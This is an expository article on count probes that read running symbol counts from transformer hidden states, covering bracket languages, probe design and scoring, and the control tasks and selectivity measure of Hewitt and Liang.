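# Reading symbol counts from neural network representations: count probes and their control tasks

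## Running counts, hidden states and the question a probe answers

A count probe is a small model trained to read a running count from a larger neural network. The running count is the number of times a symbol has occurred in the input so far. The larger network has already learned another task, usually predicting which symbol can come next, and its weights stay fixed while the probe learns. If the probe gets the count right on strings outside its training data, the count is in some sense available inside the network. It is hard to determine in what sense, because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the network. Researchers therefore often train the same probe again on random or scrambled labels for comparison, which they call a control task.

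### How a string becomes hidden states

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, the units into which a fixed procedure cuts its input. In experiments on bracket strings every symbol is one token; in a large language model a token is often a word or part of a word. The network starts from a learned vector for each token and usually adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer an attention step adds to the vector at one position a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and a feed-forward step (a small network of its own, abbreviated MLP) then transforms each position's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks,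 write one layer as follows, leaving out normalisation:

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ stands for the vectors at all positions after layer $\ell$, and the hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $t$. A string of four symbols therefore has four hidden states per layer. The small bracket-reading transformers in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025) have one layer, and each hidden state is a list of 64 numbers.

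These networks use causal attention. Before the network turns its attention scores into weights, a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) explain in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* that a single pass over the input produces one vector per position, and that the vector at position $t$ therefore depends only on tokens 1 to $t$, the prefix. For example, the strings `([)]` and `([])` have identical hidden states at their first two positions and can differ only from the third onwards. A probe at position $t$ can read only information that comes from the prefix, and a running count depends only on the prefix.

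### Counting brackets

For an ordinary symbol, the running count at position $t$ is the number of times it occurs among the first $t$ symbols. For brackets it is the number of openings minus the number of closings, with a separate counter for each type of bracket. An opening bracket adds 1 to its own counter and a closing bracket subtracts 1. The string `([)]` goes like this:

| Position | Symbol read | Round counter | Square counter | Symbols allowed next |
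|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | 0 | 0 | either opening |
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 0 | either opening, `)` |
| 2 | `[` | 1 | 1 | either opening, `)`, `]` |
| 3 | `)` | 0 | 1 | either opening, `]` |
| 4 | `]` | 0 | 0 | either opening |

Neither counter drops below zero and both finish at zero, so each type of bracket is balanced on its own. The formal language Shuffle-2 is the set of all strings that meet this condition.

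Shuffle-k is built from Dyck-1, the set of balanced strings of one bracket type. Dyck-1 contains the empty string, any balanced string with a pair of brackets around it, and any two balanced strings written one after the other. Shuffle-k is the set of all strings formed by interleaving k Dyck-1 strings, each with its own bracket type, while keeping the order within each. The strings `()` and `[]` have six interleavings, including `([)]`. The string `])[(` is not in Shuffle-2 because its first symbol takes the square-bracket counter to −1.

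Shuffle-2 is easy to confuse with Dyck-2, which also has two bracket types but requires proper nesting and so excludes `([)]`. Researchers who study counting choose shuffle languages because counters are enough to recognize them. Recognizing Dyck-2 also requires remembering the order of the open brackets, which counters don't record. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that the number of configurations a counter machine can be in grows only polynomially with input length, while Dyck-2 requires exponentially many. For example, there are $2^n$ possible runs of $n$ opening brackets, and each needs a different sequence of closing brackets, but two counters, one for each type, can distinguish only $n+1$ cases.

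A counter machine, as described in Merrill (2020), *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, is a finite-state automaton with a finite number of integer counters. For each symbol it reads, it adds a constant to each counter or resets it to zero, then moves to its next state. These updates depend only on the symbol, the current state and which counters are zero. The machine accepts the string if its final state and the final pattern of zero and nonzero counters are on a list fixed in advance. Merrill's example accepts strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. On `aabb` its counter runs 1, 2, 1, 0 and it accepts; on `aaba` the last `a` sends it to a rejecting state with the counter at 1.

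A counter language is a set of strings that a counter machine can recognise. In *Counter Machines and Counter Languages* (1968), Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg compared these languages with those that similarly restricted Turing machines recognise, particularly when the machines work in real time, taking one step per symbol. The time restriction matters because a machine with two counters and unlimited time can compute anything a general-purpose computer can.

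Papers on bracket languages often refer to stack depth instead of a count. A stack is a memory in which items are added and removed only at the top. Tiwari and colleagues describe Shuffle-k with k stacks, one per bracket type. An opening bracket goes onto its stack, and a closing bracket takes one off. Every item on a given stack is the same symbol, so the stack can differ only in its height, which is the number of openings minus closings. A probe that reads stack depth in these languages is therefore evidence of a number, but not of a stack that holds different items in order, because these languages never require one.

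### Why counts make a good test case

Counts appeal to researchers because the right answer is always known. The rule by which the count changes is exact, so a few lines of code can compute the true count at every position of every string, without human annotators. The count also can't be determined from any single symbol. A closing round bracket can leave its counter at 0, 3 or 12, depending on everything before it. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, chose the counting of identical items for this property, since every item adds to the total but no single item reveals it. (The "probe" of their title is the counting test itself.) Part-of-speech tags, a common subject of earlier probing work, can mostly be predicted from the word alone, because many words nearly always carry the same tag.

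In the bracket tasks, which symbols may come next depends only on whether each counter is zero (last column of the table above). The correct prediction is the same after one unclosed round bracket as after nine. A network could in principle predict perfectly with final hidden states that only separate zero from nonzero. A probe that recovers the exact depth from these states therefore finds more information than the network's output requires. This makes the result more interesting, but leaves doubt about what the extra information is for.

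Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) observe in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* that a transformer has no recurrence and starts its computation from scratch at each step, so it cannot keep a counter and update it directly. Their construction instead reserves a coordinate for each bracket type. Each opening bracket contributes +1 and each closing bracket −1 to the coordinate for its type, and attention takes the plain average over the prefix. The result is the depth for that type divided by the number of symbols read. For `([)]`, the square-bracket coordinate is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 0 after successive symbols. The sign of this number is enough to tell which closing brackets are allowed, but recovering the count also requires the position.

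Their construction also shows how a count can be missing altogether. On the strings `(`, `((` and `(((`, the average is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/3, all equal to 1. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove more generally that a transformer without position vectors produces the same hidden state at every step of a run of identical symbols, however many layers it has, so no probe could tell a count of one from a count of three from these states.

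### What a probe tests

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method. A network $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output, and $f_l(x)$ is its internal representation at layer $l$. The probe $g$ is a second model that maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$. The experimenter trains $g$ on examples with known values of $z$ and then scores it. For bracket counts, each training example pairs a hidden state $h_t^{(l)}$ with $c_i(t)$, the depth of the $i$-th stack at position $t$. This notation comes from *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026).

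Belinkov traces the method to studies of word vectors in 2015. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) presented an early version closer to counting in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They trained networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions and formed hypotheses about what the networks tracked as they did so. Each hypothesis implied that the hidden state would contain certain information at every time step, and a classifier tested for that information. A count probe applies the same test to the hypothesis that the network keeps count.

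Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe may score well either because the representation encodes the property or because the probe has learned the task itself. They state that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. So if the hidden state preserves the prefix in a scrambled but recoverable form, a large enough probe can unscramble the prefix and count the brackets on its own.

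Hidden states usually preserve the whole input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer language model, different prompts give different hidden states at the last token, with probability one over the random starting weights. The team also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. If every prefix has its own hidden state, the state determines the prefix and therefore the count, even before training. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and does not cover every network (transformers without position vectors are an exception, as the run of identical brackets shows). But for ordinary language models, asking only whether the state contains the count tells us almost nothing. Short prompts can also be recovered in practice. Słowikowski and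 Majewski used their most thorough search to reconstruct 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last-layer states at all positions.

The remaining question is how easily the count can be extracted, which depends on the probe as much as on the network. A simple probe that succeeds is unlikely to have done the counting itself. A low score is ambiguous because, as Barez and colleagues note, the property may be absent or the probe may be too weak to extract it.

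No probe score, however good the controls, can show whether the network uses the count to produce its output. The count may be decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the hidden state on unseen data, even if the network never uses it. Belinkov calls this disconnect between probe and network a main limitation of the method. Barez and colleagues mention that it can arise, for example, when a hidden state carries information left over from earlier processing that plays no part in later computation.

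*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example of how much a probe's accuracy can differ from the network's. Let the correct label $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final hidden state equal $Z$. The network gives the first answer a score of 0 and the second a score of $Z-2$, and picks the higher. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the network always picks the first answer and is right half the time, while a probe on the hidden state would be right every time.

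Testing whether a network uses a count requires changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes. Dai and Fan did this in six open-weight language models. At every depth they examined, a linear readout recovered the running count from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. When they moved that state along the readout direction, the models' answers stayed the same almost everywhere. When they replaced the whole final-layer state with one from another prompt, the models produced the first token of the other prompt's answer.

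## How a count probe is built, trained and scored

To build a count probe, the experimenter samples strings, runs the frozen network on them and pairs each hidden state with the true count. The experimenter then splits the pairs into a training set and a test set, fits the probe on the training set and scores it on the test set. The choice of probe, score and split affects what a high score means.

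### From strings to training pairs

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes the full procedure. The networks are small transformers that read random strings of four symbols (a, b and their inverses) and keep three running totals. The first is the net number of a's, where each a adds 1 and each inverse a subtracts 1. The second is the same count for b. The third changes at each b or inverse b by the net number of a's read so far, so keeping the first total is useful for computing the third.

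Zhang and Li drew 2,048 strings of 100 symbols to fit their probe and another 2,048 to test it. For each string, they recorded the 256 activations at one layer and one position and computed the true count from the string itself. They standardised each activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They calculated both numbers from the fitting strings only, so the test strings could not influence the probe. At position 64, the probe's rounded output matched the number of preceding a's in all 499 test strings with a b there. At position 100, it was right on 99.2%.

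For bracket strings, Tiwari and colleagues collected 10,000 pairs from strings of 2 to 50 symbols and used 8,000 for training and 2,000 for validation. They trained a separate probe for each bracket type. Splitting such data by string is safer than splitting it by hidden state, because neighbouring states from one string share nearly all of their prefix.

### The probes and their losses

The probes for bracket depth are usually classifiers, which treat each possible count as a class. With $C$ classes and a hidden state $h$ of $d$ numbers, the linear probe that Singh uses computes one score per class:

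$$f(h) = Wh + b, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{C \times d},\quad b \in \mathbb{R}^{C}$$

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $f_c(h)$ is the score for count $c$, its probability is

$$p_c(h) = \frac{\exp f_c(h)}{\sum_{j} \exp f_j(h)}$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the true count $c$, summed over the training pairs:

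$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(h,c)} \ln p_c(h)$$

The loss for a pair is zero if the probe puts all its probability on the true count, and it grows without limit as the probability on that count approaches zero. The loss does not depend on how far the wrong counts are from the true one. If the true depth is 3, moving probability from 3 to 4 raises the loss as much as moving the same amount to 9.

Ridge regression treats the count as a quantity. The probe outputs a single number, $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$, and its loss over $N$ pairs is

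$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - w\cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Zhang and Li used 0.001. A formula gives the best weights directly, so ridge regression needs no gradient descent. The experimenter must choose $\lambda$, and choosing the value with the best test score would inflate that score. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which uses ridge regression to decode places and times, chooses $\lambda$ by cross-validation within the training set, from twenty values between 0.01 and 1,000.

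To check its ridge probes, *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) also estimates a linear direction for the count using linear discriminant analysis, differences between means and principal components.

An MLP probe puts at least one nonlinear layer between the hidden state and the output. With one hidden layer it computes

$$f(h) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It can use either loss. Tiwari and colleagues trained classifiers that ranged from a linear probe to six layers with a width of 128. The sizes differ a lot, even for a hidden state of only 64 numbers and ten possible counts:

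| Probe | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | one number | 65 |
| Linear softmax | ten class scores | 650 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 128 | ten class scores | 9,610 |

The linear softmax probe has 64 × 10 weights and 10 biases. The MLP has 64 × 128 + 128 parameters in its hidden layer and 128 × 10 + 10 in its output layer. Each additional hidden layer of the same width adds 16,512 parameters.

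Tiwari and colleagues also ran their procedure on a transformer that had never been trained. They built it with Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights, so that it recognises Dyck-1 by a known algorithm. Both classification and regression probes recovered the stack depth from it. This is a useful positive control, because a procedure that failed here could not be trusted to find a count in any other network.

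### Reading an integer from one coordinate

It isn't obvious that a linear classifier can read a count at all. Its scores are straight-line functions of the hidden state, and 7 lies between 6 and 8, so the score for 7 has to win in the middle of the line and lose on both sides. This turns out to be easy. Suppose that one coordinate $x$ of the hidden state equals the count plus some noise. The nearest integer to $x$ is the $c$ that minimises

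$$(x-c)^2 = x^2 - 2cx + c^2$$

The term $x^2$ is the same for every $c$, so we can drop it. The nearest integer is then the $c$ with the largest value of

$$s_c(x) = 2cx - c^2$$

A linear probe can use the score $2cx - c^2$ for class $c$, with weight $2c$ and bias $-c^2$. If $x = 3.2$, the classes 2, 3 and 4 score 8.8, 10.2 and 9.6, so the probe predicts 3. Neighbouring classes tie when $x$ is halfway between their integers. Geometrically, each score is a tangent to the parabola $x^2$, and the probe picks the highest tangent. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) includes a construction that uses the same arrangement inside a network, where a single hidden neuron carries the count and the linear output layer converts it into a class.

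The argument also applies to vectors. If $\mu_c$ is the average hidden state for count $c$, the score $2\mu_c \cdot h - \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$ is highest for the count whose average is nearest to the hidden state $h$. This is true whether the averages lie on a line, on a curve, or in unrelated directions. So a successful linear softmax probe shows that the states for different counts are separable, but not that the network has anything like a number line.

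Ridge regression is more demanding, because it needs the state to move by equal steps along some direction as the count increases. Representations of real counts don't always do this. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) finds that a language model represents the number of characters in the current line along a curved path in a six-dimensional subspace. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fits linear regressions for a character count to each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's language models, and the best layer reaches an R² of 0.86 (defined below; 1 is perfect). A shortfall like this could come from curvature as well as from missing information.

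### When the state holds a fraction

The derivation assumed that the hidden state contains the count. But attention may produce a proportion instead, as the averaging construction for brackets showed. If $k$ of the first $t$ symbols are a's, that proportion is $k/t$. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) proves a result of this form for causal attention, with $t+1$ in the denominator. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that writing a string twice doubles every count but leaves an average unchanged.

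To recover $k$, something has to multiply the fraction $f = k/t$ by the position $t$. A linear regression can't do this, however the hidden state stores the position, because it can only add a contribution from the fraction to a contribution from the position. Consider four cases, with the true count in each cell:

| | $t = 4$ | $t = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f = 1/4$ | 1 | 4 |
| $f = 1$ | 4 | 16 |

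If each prediction is a number for the row plus a number for the column, the predictions on the two diagonals must have the same total. The true counts total 17 on one diagonal and 8 on the other, a difference of 9. The sizes of the regression's four errors must therefore add up to at least 9, so at least one prediction is off by 2.25 or more.

A probe fitted at a single position $t$ can't distinguish the count from the fraction (the count divided by $t$), because $t is constant and the two differ only in scale. It is therefore weaker evidence than a probe that works across positions. Zhang and Li also ran this stronger test, fitting one ridge probe to the net number of a's, using 4,096 strings at nine positions from 8 to 100. From position 16 onwards, its R² was at least 0.993 in all three of their networks. When they allowed a separate rescaling of the output at each position, the best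 factors stayed between 0.973 and 1.016. A probe that was reading the fraction would have needed factors that grow in proportion to $t$, so these hidden states contain the count itself in linear form. They also contain the fraction, which a second shared probe read well from the same layer. Zhang and Li conclude that a readable count does not identify a unique code.

Classifiers behave differently. Dividing every class score by the same positive number doesn't change which score is highest, so a probe may use

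$$\frac{2ck - c^2}{t} = 2c\cdot\frac{k}{t} - c^2\cdot\frac{1}{t}$$

To read a count $k$ at position $t$, a linear softmax probe can give each class $c$ the score $2c(k/t) - c^2(1/t)$, which is linear in $k/t$ and $1/t$. At $t = 10$ with a fraction of 0.3, the classes 2, 3 and 4 score 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and the probe correctly answers 3. The probe can therefore read exact counts from a state that holds only the fraction and the reciprocal of the position, even if the network has never combined them. Transformers can easily produce both numbers. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) gives a construction in which a single attention layer outputs each count divided by the string length, along with the reciprocal of the length, which it gets from a marker token. The true class beats its neighbours by only $1/t$, so the same amount of noise is more likely to change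 the probe's answer on longer strings.

An MLP probe doesn't need the reciprocal, because it can form the product itself. One way uses the identity

$$f\,t = \frac{(f+t)^2 - (f-t)^2}{4}$$

with ReLU units approximating each square by a chain of straight segments. If the hidden state holds the fraction and the position separately, such a probe can output the right count although the network never computed it. This is the problem of probe capacity in its plainest form for counts: the last step of the counting took place in the probe. Width sets some limit on what a probe can reconstruct. Yehudai and colleagues consider a network whose attention step yields $1/k$, and prove that an MLP with ReLU units needs a width proportional to the context length to turn this reciprocal back into the right integer.

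### An MLP regression from 2024

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used MLP probes to compare the counts held by different kinds of network. The networks read several strings from a formal language that was not in their training data and had to continue in the same language. A simple strategy is to keep n-gram counts, which record how often each symbol has followed the most recent one or two symbols. To test for such counts, the researchers gave the probe a hidden state and a query symbol, and trained it to predict how many times that symbol had followed the current context.

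The probe projects the hidden state to a shorter vector, embeds the query n-gram as a vector of the same length, and multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate. Both vectors and their product then pass through a two-layer MLP, which outputs one number and is trained with mean squared error. The team trained a separate probe for each layer and reported the best one. The multiplication helps the probe select the part of the state relevant to the query, which it needs to do if it handles many different n-grams, but it also gives the probe considerable computational power of its own.

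Probes on transformers had clearly lower error than probes on recurrent or convolutional networks when predicting relative frequencies in two- and three-symbol sequences, but this advantage vanished when the target was the raw count. This would be expected if attention produces proportions, though the experiment did not test that explanation. Comparing the networks is more informative than looking at any single error, because a low error for one network might be due mostly to the probe, while a difference between networks given the same kind of probe is harder to explain that way.

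### Scores for a count

The most direct score is the exact-match rate, the share of test cases in which the output equals the true count, after rounding if the probe is a regression. The within-one rate also accepts misses of one. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, in units of the count, and mean absolute error is the average size of a miss. Papers that use regression usually lead with R²:

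$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ is the variance of the true counts in the test set, which is their average squared distance from their mean. Perfect prediction gives a score of 1, always predicting the mean gives 0, and doing worse than that gives a negative score.

A probe can have an R² close to 1 and still get the count wrong most of the time. Suppose the counts 1 to 50 are equally common and the probe's error follows a normal distribution around zero. The variance of the counts is (50² − 1)/12, or about 208, so an error with standard deviation 1 gives an R² of 1 − 1/208, or about 0.995. Rounding the probe's output gives the right count only if the error is smaller than one half, which happens 38% of the time.

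| Standard deviation of error | R² | Exact match | Within one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 38% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 68% | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.9998 | 99% | 100% |

R² also depends on the range of counts in the test set. If the counts run only from 1 to 5, their variance is 2, and the same error of 1 gives an R² of 0.5 with exact match still at 38%. Comparing R² between experiments, or even between positions in one experiment, is therefore risky. In one of Zhang and Li's networks, the shared probe's R² rises from 0.9977 at position 32 to 0.9986 at position 100, even though its estimated typical error grows from about 0.19 to 0.26. These estimates follow from the R² values and the variance of the net count in their random strings, which is about $t/2$ at position $t$.

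In Dai and Fan's readouts from large models, too, a high R² did not guarantee exact counts. On held-out counts, R² was between 0.94 and 0.999, while the RMSE ranged from 0.2 to 3.2 items. In most of the places they probed, the error was larger than half an item, too large for the linear readout to support exact counting.

When one count is common, a probe can score well on exact match by always guessing it. If 60% of positions have depth 1, a probe that always answers 1 scores 60%, even though its R² is zero or below. An exact-match rate therefore needs to be compared with the majority-class rate, which is 60% here.

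Akyürek and colleagues scored their probes by relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the true count. An error of one is 50% when the true count is 2 but only 2% when it is 50, so the score depends heavily on small counts. Relative error is also undefined when the true count is zero, but they included only n-grams that had already occurred at least once.

### Why whole counts should be held out

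Language models have hidden states with thousands of coordinates, while an experiment may cover only a few dozen counts. Suppose that there is one hidden state for each count. A regression without a penalty then has to satisfy one equation per count, $w\cdot h_i + b = y_i$, and it has $d + 1$ unknowns to do it with. If there are more coordinates than counts, and the states are in general position, an exact solution always exists. The training R² is 1. It would also be 1 if someone had shuffled the counts, so it carries no information. Dai and Fan call the in-sample R² vacuous for this reason. (With many different states per count there are more equations, and a perfect fit is no longer automatic.)

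In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) used states from only 13 prompts. Each prompt was a list of one repeated word, with one prompt for each length from 3 to 15. Venkatesh fitted a ridge probe to the states from twelve prompts, predicted the count for the thirteenth, and repeated this until each prompt had been held out once. Every prediction was therefore for a count absent from the probe's training data.

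In Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, the R² was above 0.99 from the first layer on, but −0.17 at the embedding layer, before any attention. The embedding of the prompt's last token is the same whatever the length of the list, so the probe can do no better than predict the average of the twelve training counts. Leaving a count out shifts that average slightly away from it, so each error is 13/12 of the held-out count's distance from the overall mean. This gives an R² of 1 − (13/12)², or −0.17. A probe with no information about the count therefore scores −0.17, and the scores at later layers should be compared with that rather than with zero.

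The test strings should include counts that were left out of training, because a probe can do well on new strings with familiar counts even if the network doesn't represent counts in order. For example, a network might give each count its own coordinate, so that coordinate 17 is 1 when the count is 17 and 0 otherwise. A regression can learn weight 17 for that coordinate, weight 18 for the next, and so on. It will be perfect on new strings, although nothing in the network's code puts 17 between 16 and 18. If the experimenter removes every example with count 17 from training, nothing gives coordinate 17 any weight, and the probe outputs only the constant $b$ when the count is 17. A code in which the state moves steadily along a line passes this test, because the neighbouring counts determine where 17 should be.

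The test works only for regressions. A softmax probe trained without examples of class 17 learns only to lower that class's score, so it will almost never predict 17, even if the hidden states lie on a perfect line. A regression avoids this problem because it treats the count as a quantity. It can also be run beyond the range of its training data, as Dai and Fan did with counts too high for the models to answer correctly.

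Holding out every example of a count from training does not rule out a probe that reads only prompt length. In a list of repeated words, length grows with the count, so such a probe will predict the held-out count just as well as one that reads the count itself.

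## The original control task and what selectivity measures

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure how much of a probe's score could come from memorising. They studied English grammar, where the inputs are words. Researchers who probe for counts have kept the name and still subtract the control-task score from the real-task score, but they have had to change the control task because the original depends on a large vocabulary.

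### Random labels that stay with the word

The real task was part-of-speech tagging. The probe receives the hidden state of one word in a sentence and predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary (a word type) and attached it to every occurrence of that word. If the draw makes "dog" an adverb, then "dog" is an adverb in every training and test sentence, whatever its role there. With $C(v)$ for the tag drawn for type $v$, the control labels for a sentence $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ are

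$$C(x_1),\ C(x_2),\ \ldots,\ C(x_T)$$

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have structure and randomness. Structure means that the word type alone determines the label, so a probe can be right on unseen sentences if it identifies the word and has memorised its label. Randomness means that the label of each type is drawn independently, so nothing else helps the probe. Neither grammar nor the labels of "dog" and "cat" help predict the label of "horse".

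If every occurrence had its own random label, a large probe might still fit the training set, but it would do no better than chance on new text. Shuffling the counts among training examples creates this kind of task.

Hewitt and Liang drew the tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data, so always guessing the commonest tag scores about the same on both tasks. The best possible control score is the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

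$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

The second control is for a task in which the probe picks the word that a given word grammatically depends on. The possible answers vary with the length of the sentence, so a fixed random label would not work. Instead, each word type was randomly assigned one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word.

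### What the probes scored on ELMo

The hidden states came from ELMo, a language model from 2018 with a layer of word embeddings and two recurrent layers above it. Hewitt and Liang probed the first recurrent layer and trained on 39,832 sentences. The accuracies for part-of-speech tags, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
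| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 10 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The large one-layer MLP and the linear probe score almost the same on the real tags, but the MLP scores 21.6 points higher on the control tags. The MLP could therefore have reached most of its 97.3% on the real tags by learning a tag for each word. The control doesn't show that it did, because it measures how much a probe can memorise, not how the probe solved the real task. The linear probe can also memorise a lot, as it gets 71.2% of the arbitrary control tags right.

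A probe's number of parameters is a poor guide to how well it can memorize control labels. A rank-10 linear probe reduces ELMo's 1,024 activations to ten numbers and computes the 45 scores from those. An MLP with ten hidden units does the same, but adds a bias to each of the ten numbers and sets negative results to zero before computing the scores. By my count of weights and biases, the linear probe has 10,735 parameters and the MLP has 10,745, yet the MLP's accuracy on the control task is 16.6 points higher.

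Small hidden layers raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. The one-layer MLP lost only 0.1 points when it shrank from 1,000 units to 10. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also raised selectivity at the right strength. Training on only 4,000 or 400 sentences did too, at least for tagging, presumably because learning a rule takes fewer examples than learning a list of words.

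Dropout, which switches off random inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably increase selectivity. With 40% dropout, the selectivity of the two-layer MLP fell from 4.2 to 3.4. Stopping training early made little difference for tagging. Both methods are meant to prevent overfitting, where a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. But a memorised control label is also correct on new data, so a probe can memorise the labels of thousands of words without overfitting in this sense.

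On the grammatical-dependency task, a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words through a single weight matrix, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but its table lists that figure for the version with dropout.) The one-layer MLP was more accurate, at 92.3%, but scored 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang think a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, and accept that an MLP may be the better choice in that case. Low selectivity leaves open whether a score came from the hidden state or from the probe's own ability to learn the task, so it isn't evidence that the hidden state lacks the property.

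### The hidden state's share in the control score

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task. This is true in the sense that no network can contain labels that someone drew at random afterwards. However, the probe has to recognise the word before it can recall the label, and some hidden states make this easier than others. Their own comparison of layers shows the effect. The table gives the linear probe's accuracies, with the control accuracy worked out from the other two columns:

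| Hidden states | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layer on ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first recurrent layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second recurrent layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Accuracy is 0.6 points higher on the first layer, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe partly uses the word's identity to predict its tag, and that this identity is easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the embeddings. They do not conclude which layer represents parts of speech better.

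In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested the assumption that the control score depends only on the probe. They ran the same control task on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with all its weights reset to random values. The score was lower on the random copy, falling from 69.6% to 45.7% for an MLP probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe. By contrast, the untrained layer in the table above had the highest control score of the three, probably because it still received ELMo's trained embeddings.

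Li and colleagues also tried a method with no separate probe. They trained a set of vectors to put in front of the input so that GPT-2 itself would output the tag. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the random network it scored 13.1% on the real tags, barely above the majority-class rate of 12.6%, while the MLP reached 47.9%. By that test, it learned the least on its own. A difference in selectivity between two layers, networks or methods can therefore come from how easily each one identifies the input, so it is safer to report accuracy on both the real and control tasks than only the difference.

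### Why the task doesn't transfer to counts

The original control task was hard for words because the vocabulary was large, but Shuffle-2 has only four symbols. The task would give each symbol a random count, for example 3 for `(`, 7 for `)`, 0 for `[` and 3 for `]`. Any probe that can recognise the current symbol would then reach 100% control accuracy, so selectivity couldn't rise above zero even for a probe that reads every running count correctly.

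The original control task also suits running counts poorly because a count belongs to a whole prefix, not to a single word as a part-of-speech tag does. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task of the original kind for part-of-speech tags in six languages, and selectivity was positive at every layer in all of them except Igbo. For news topics, which belong to a whole text, they judged control tasks inapplicable and used a probe on an untrained network as the baseline.

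If the control task treats each prefix as a type and gives it a fixed random count, the probe's control accuracy falls to chance on long random prefixes. There are more than a million strings of ten symbols over a four-symbol alphabet, so a long random prefix in the test set will almost never have occurred in training, and the probe has no memorized count to recall.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, relied on this fact instead of using a control task. They trained linear probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word, and tested them only on words that were not in the training set, so memorising a count for each training word would not help. A probe could still rely on something correlated with the count, such as word length.

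Other researchers have kept the term "selectivity" but replaced the control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns each position a fixed random label, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between strings. Selectivity figures from these different controls aren't comparable, even when all are in percentage points.

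### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the question behind control tasks is misconceived. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits that a representation $R$ provides about a property $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

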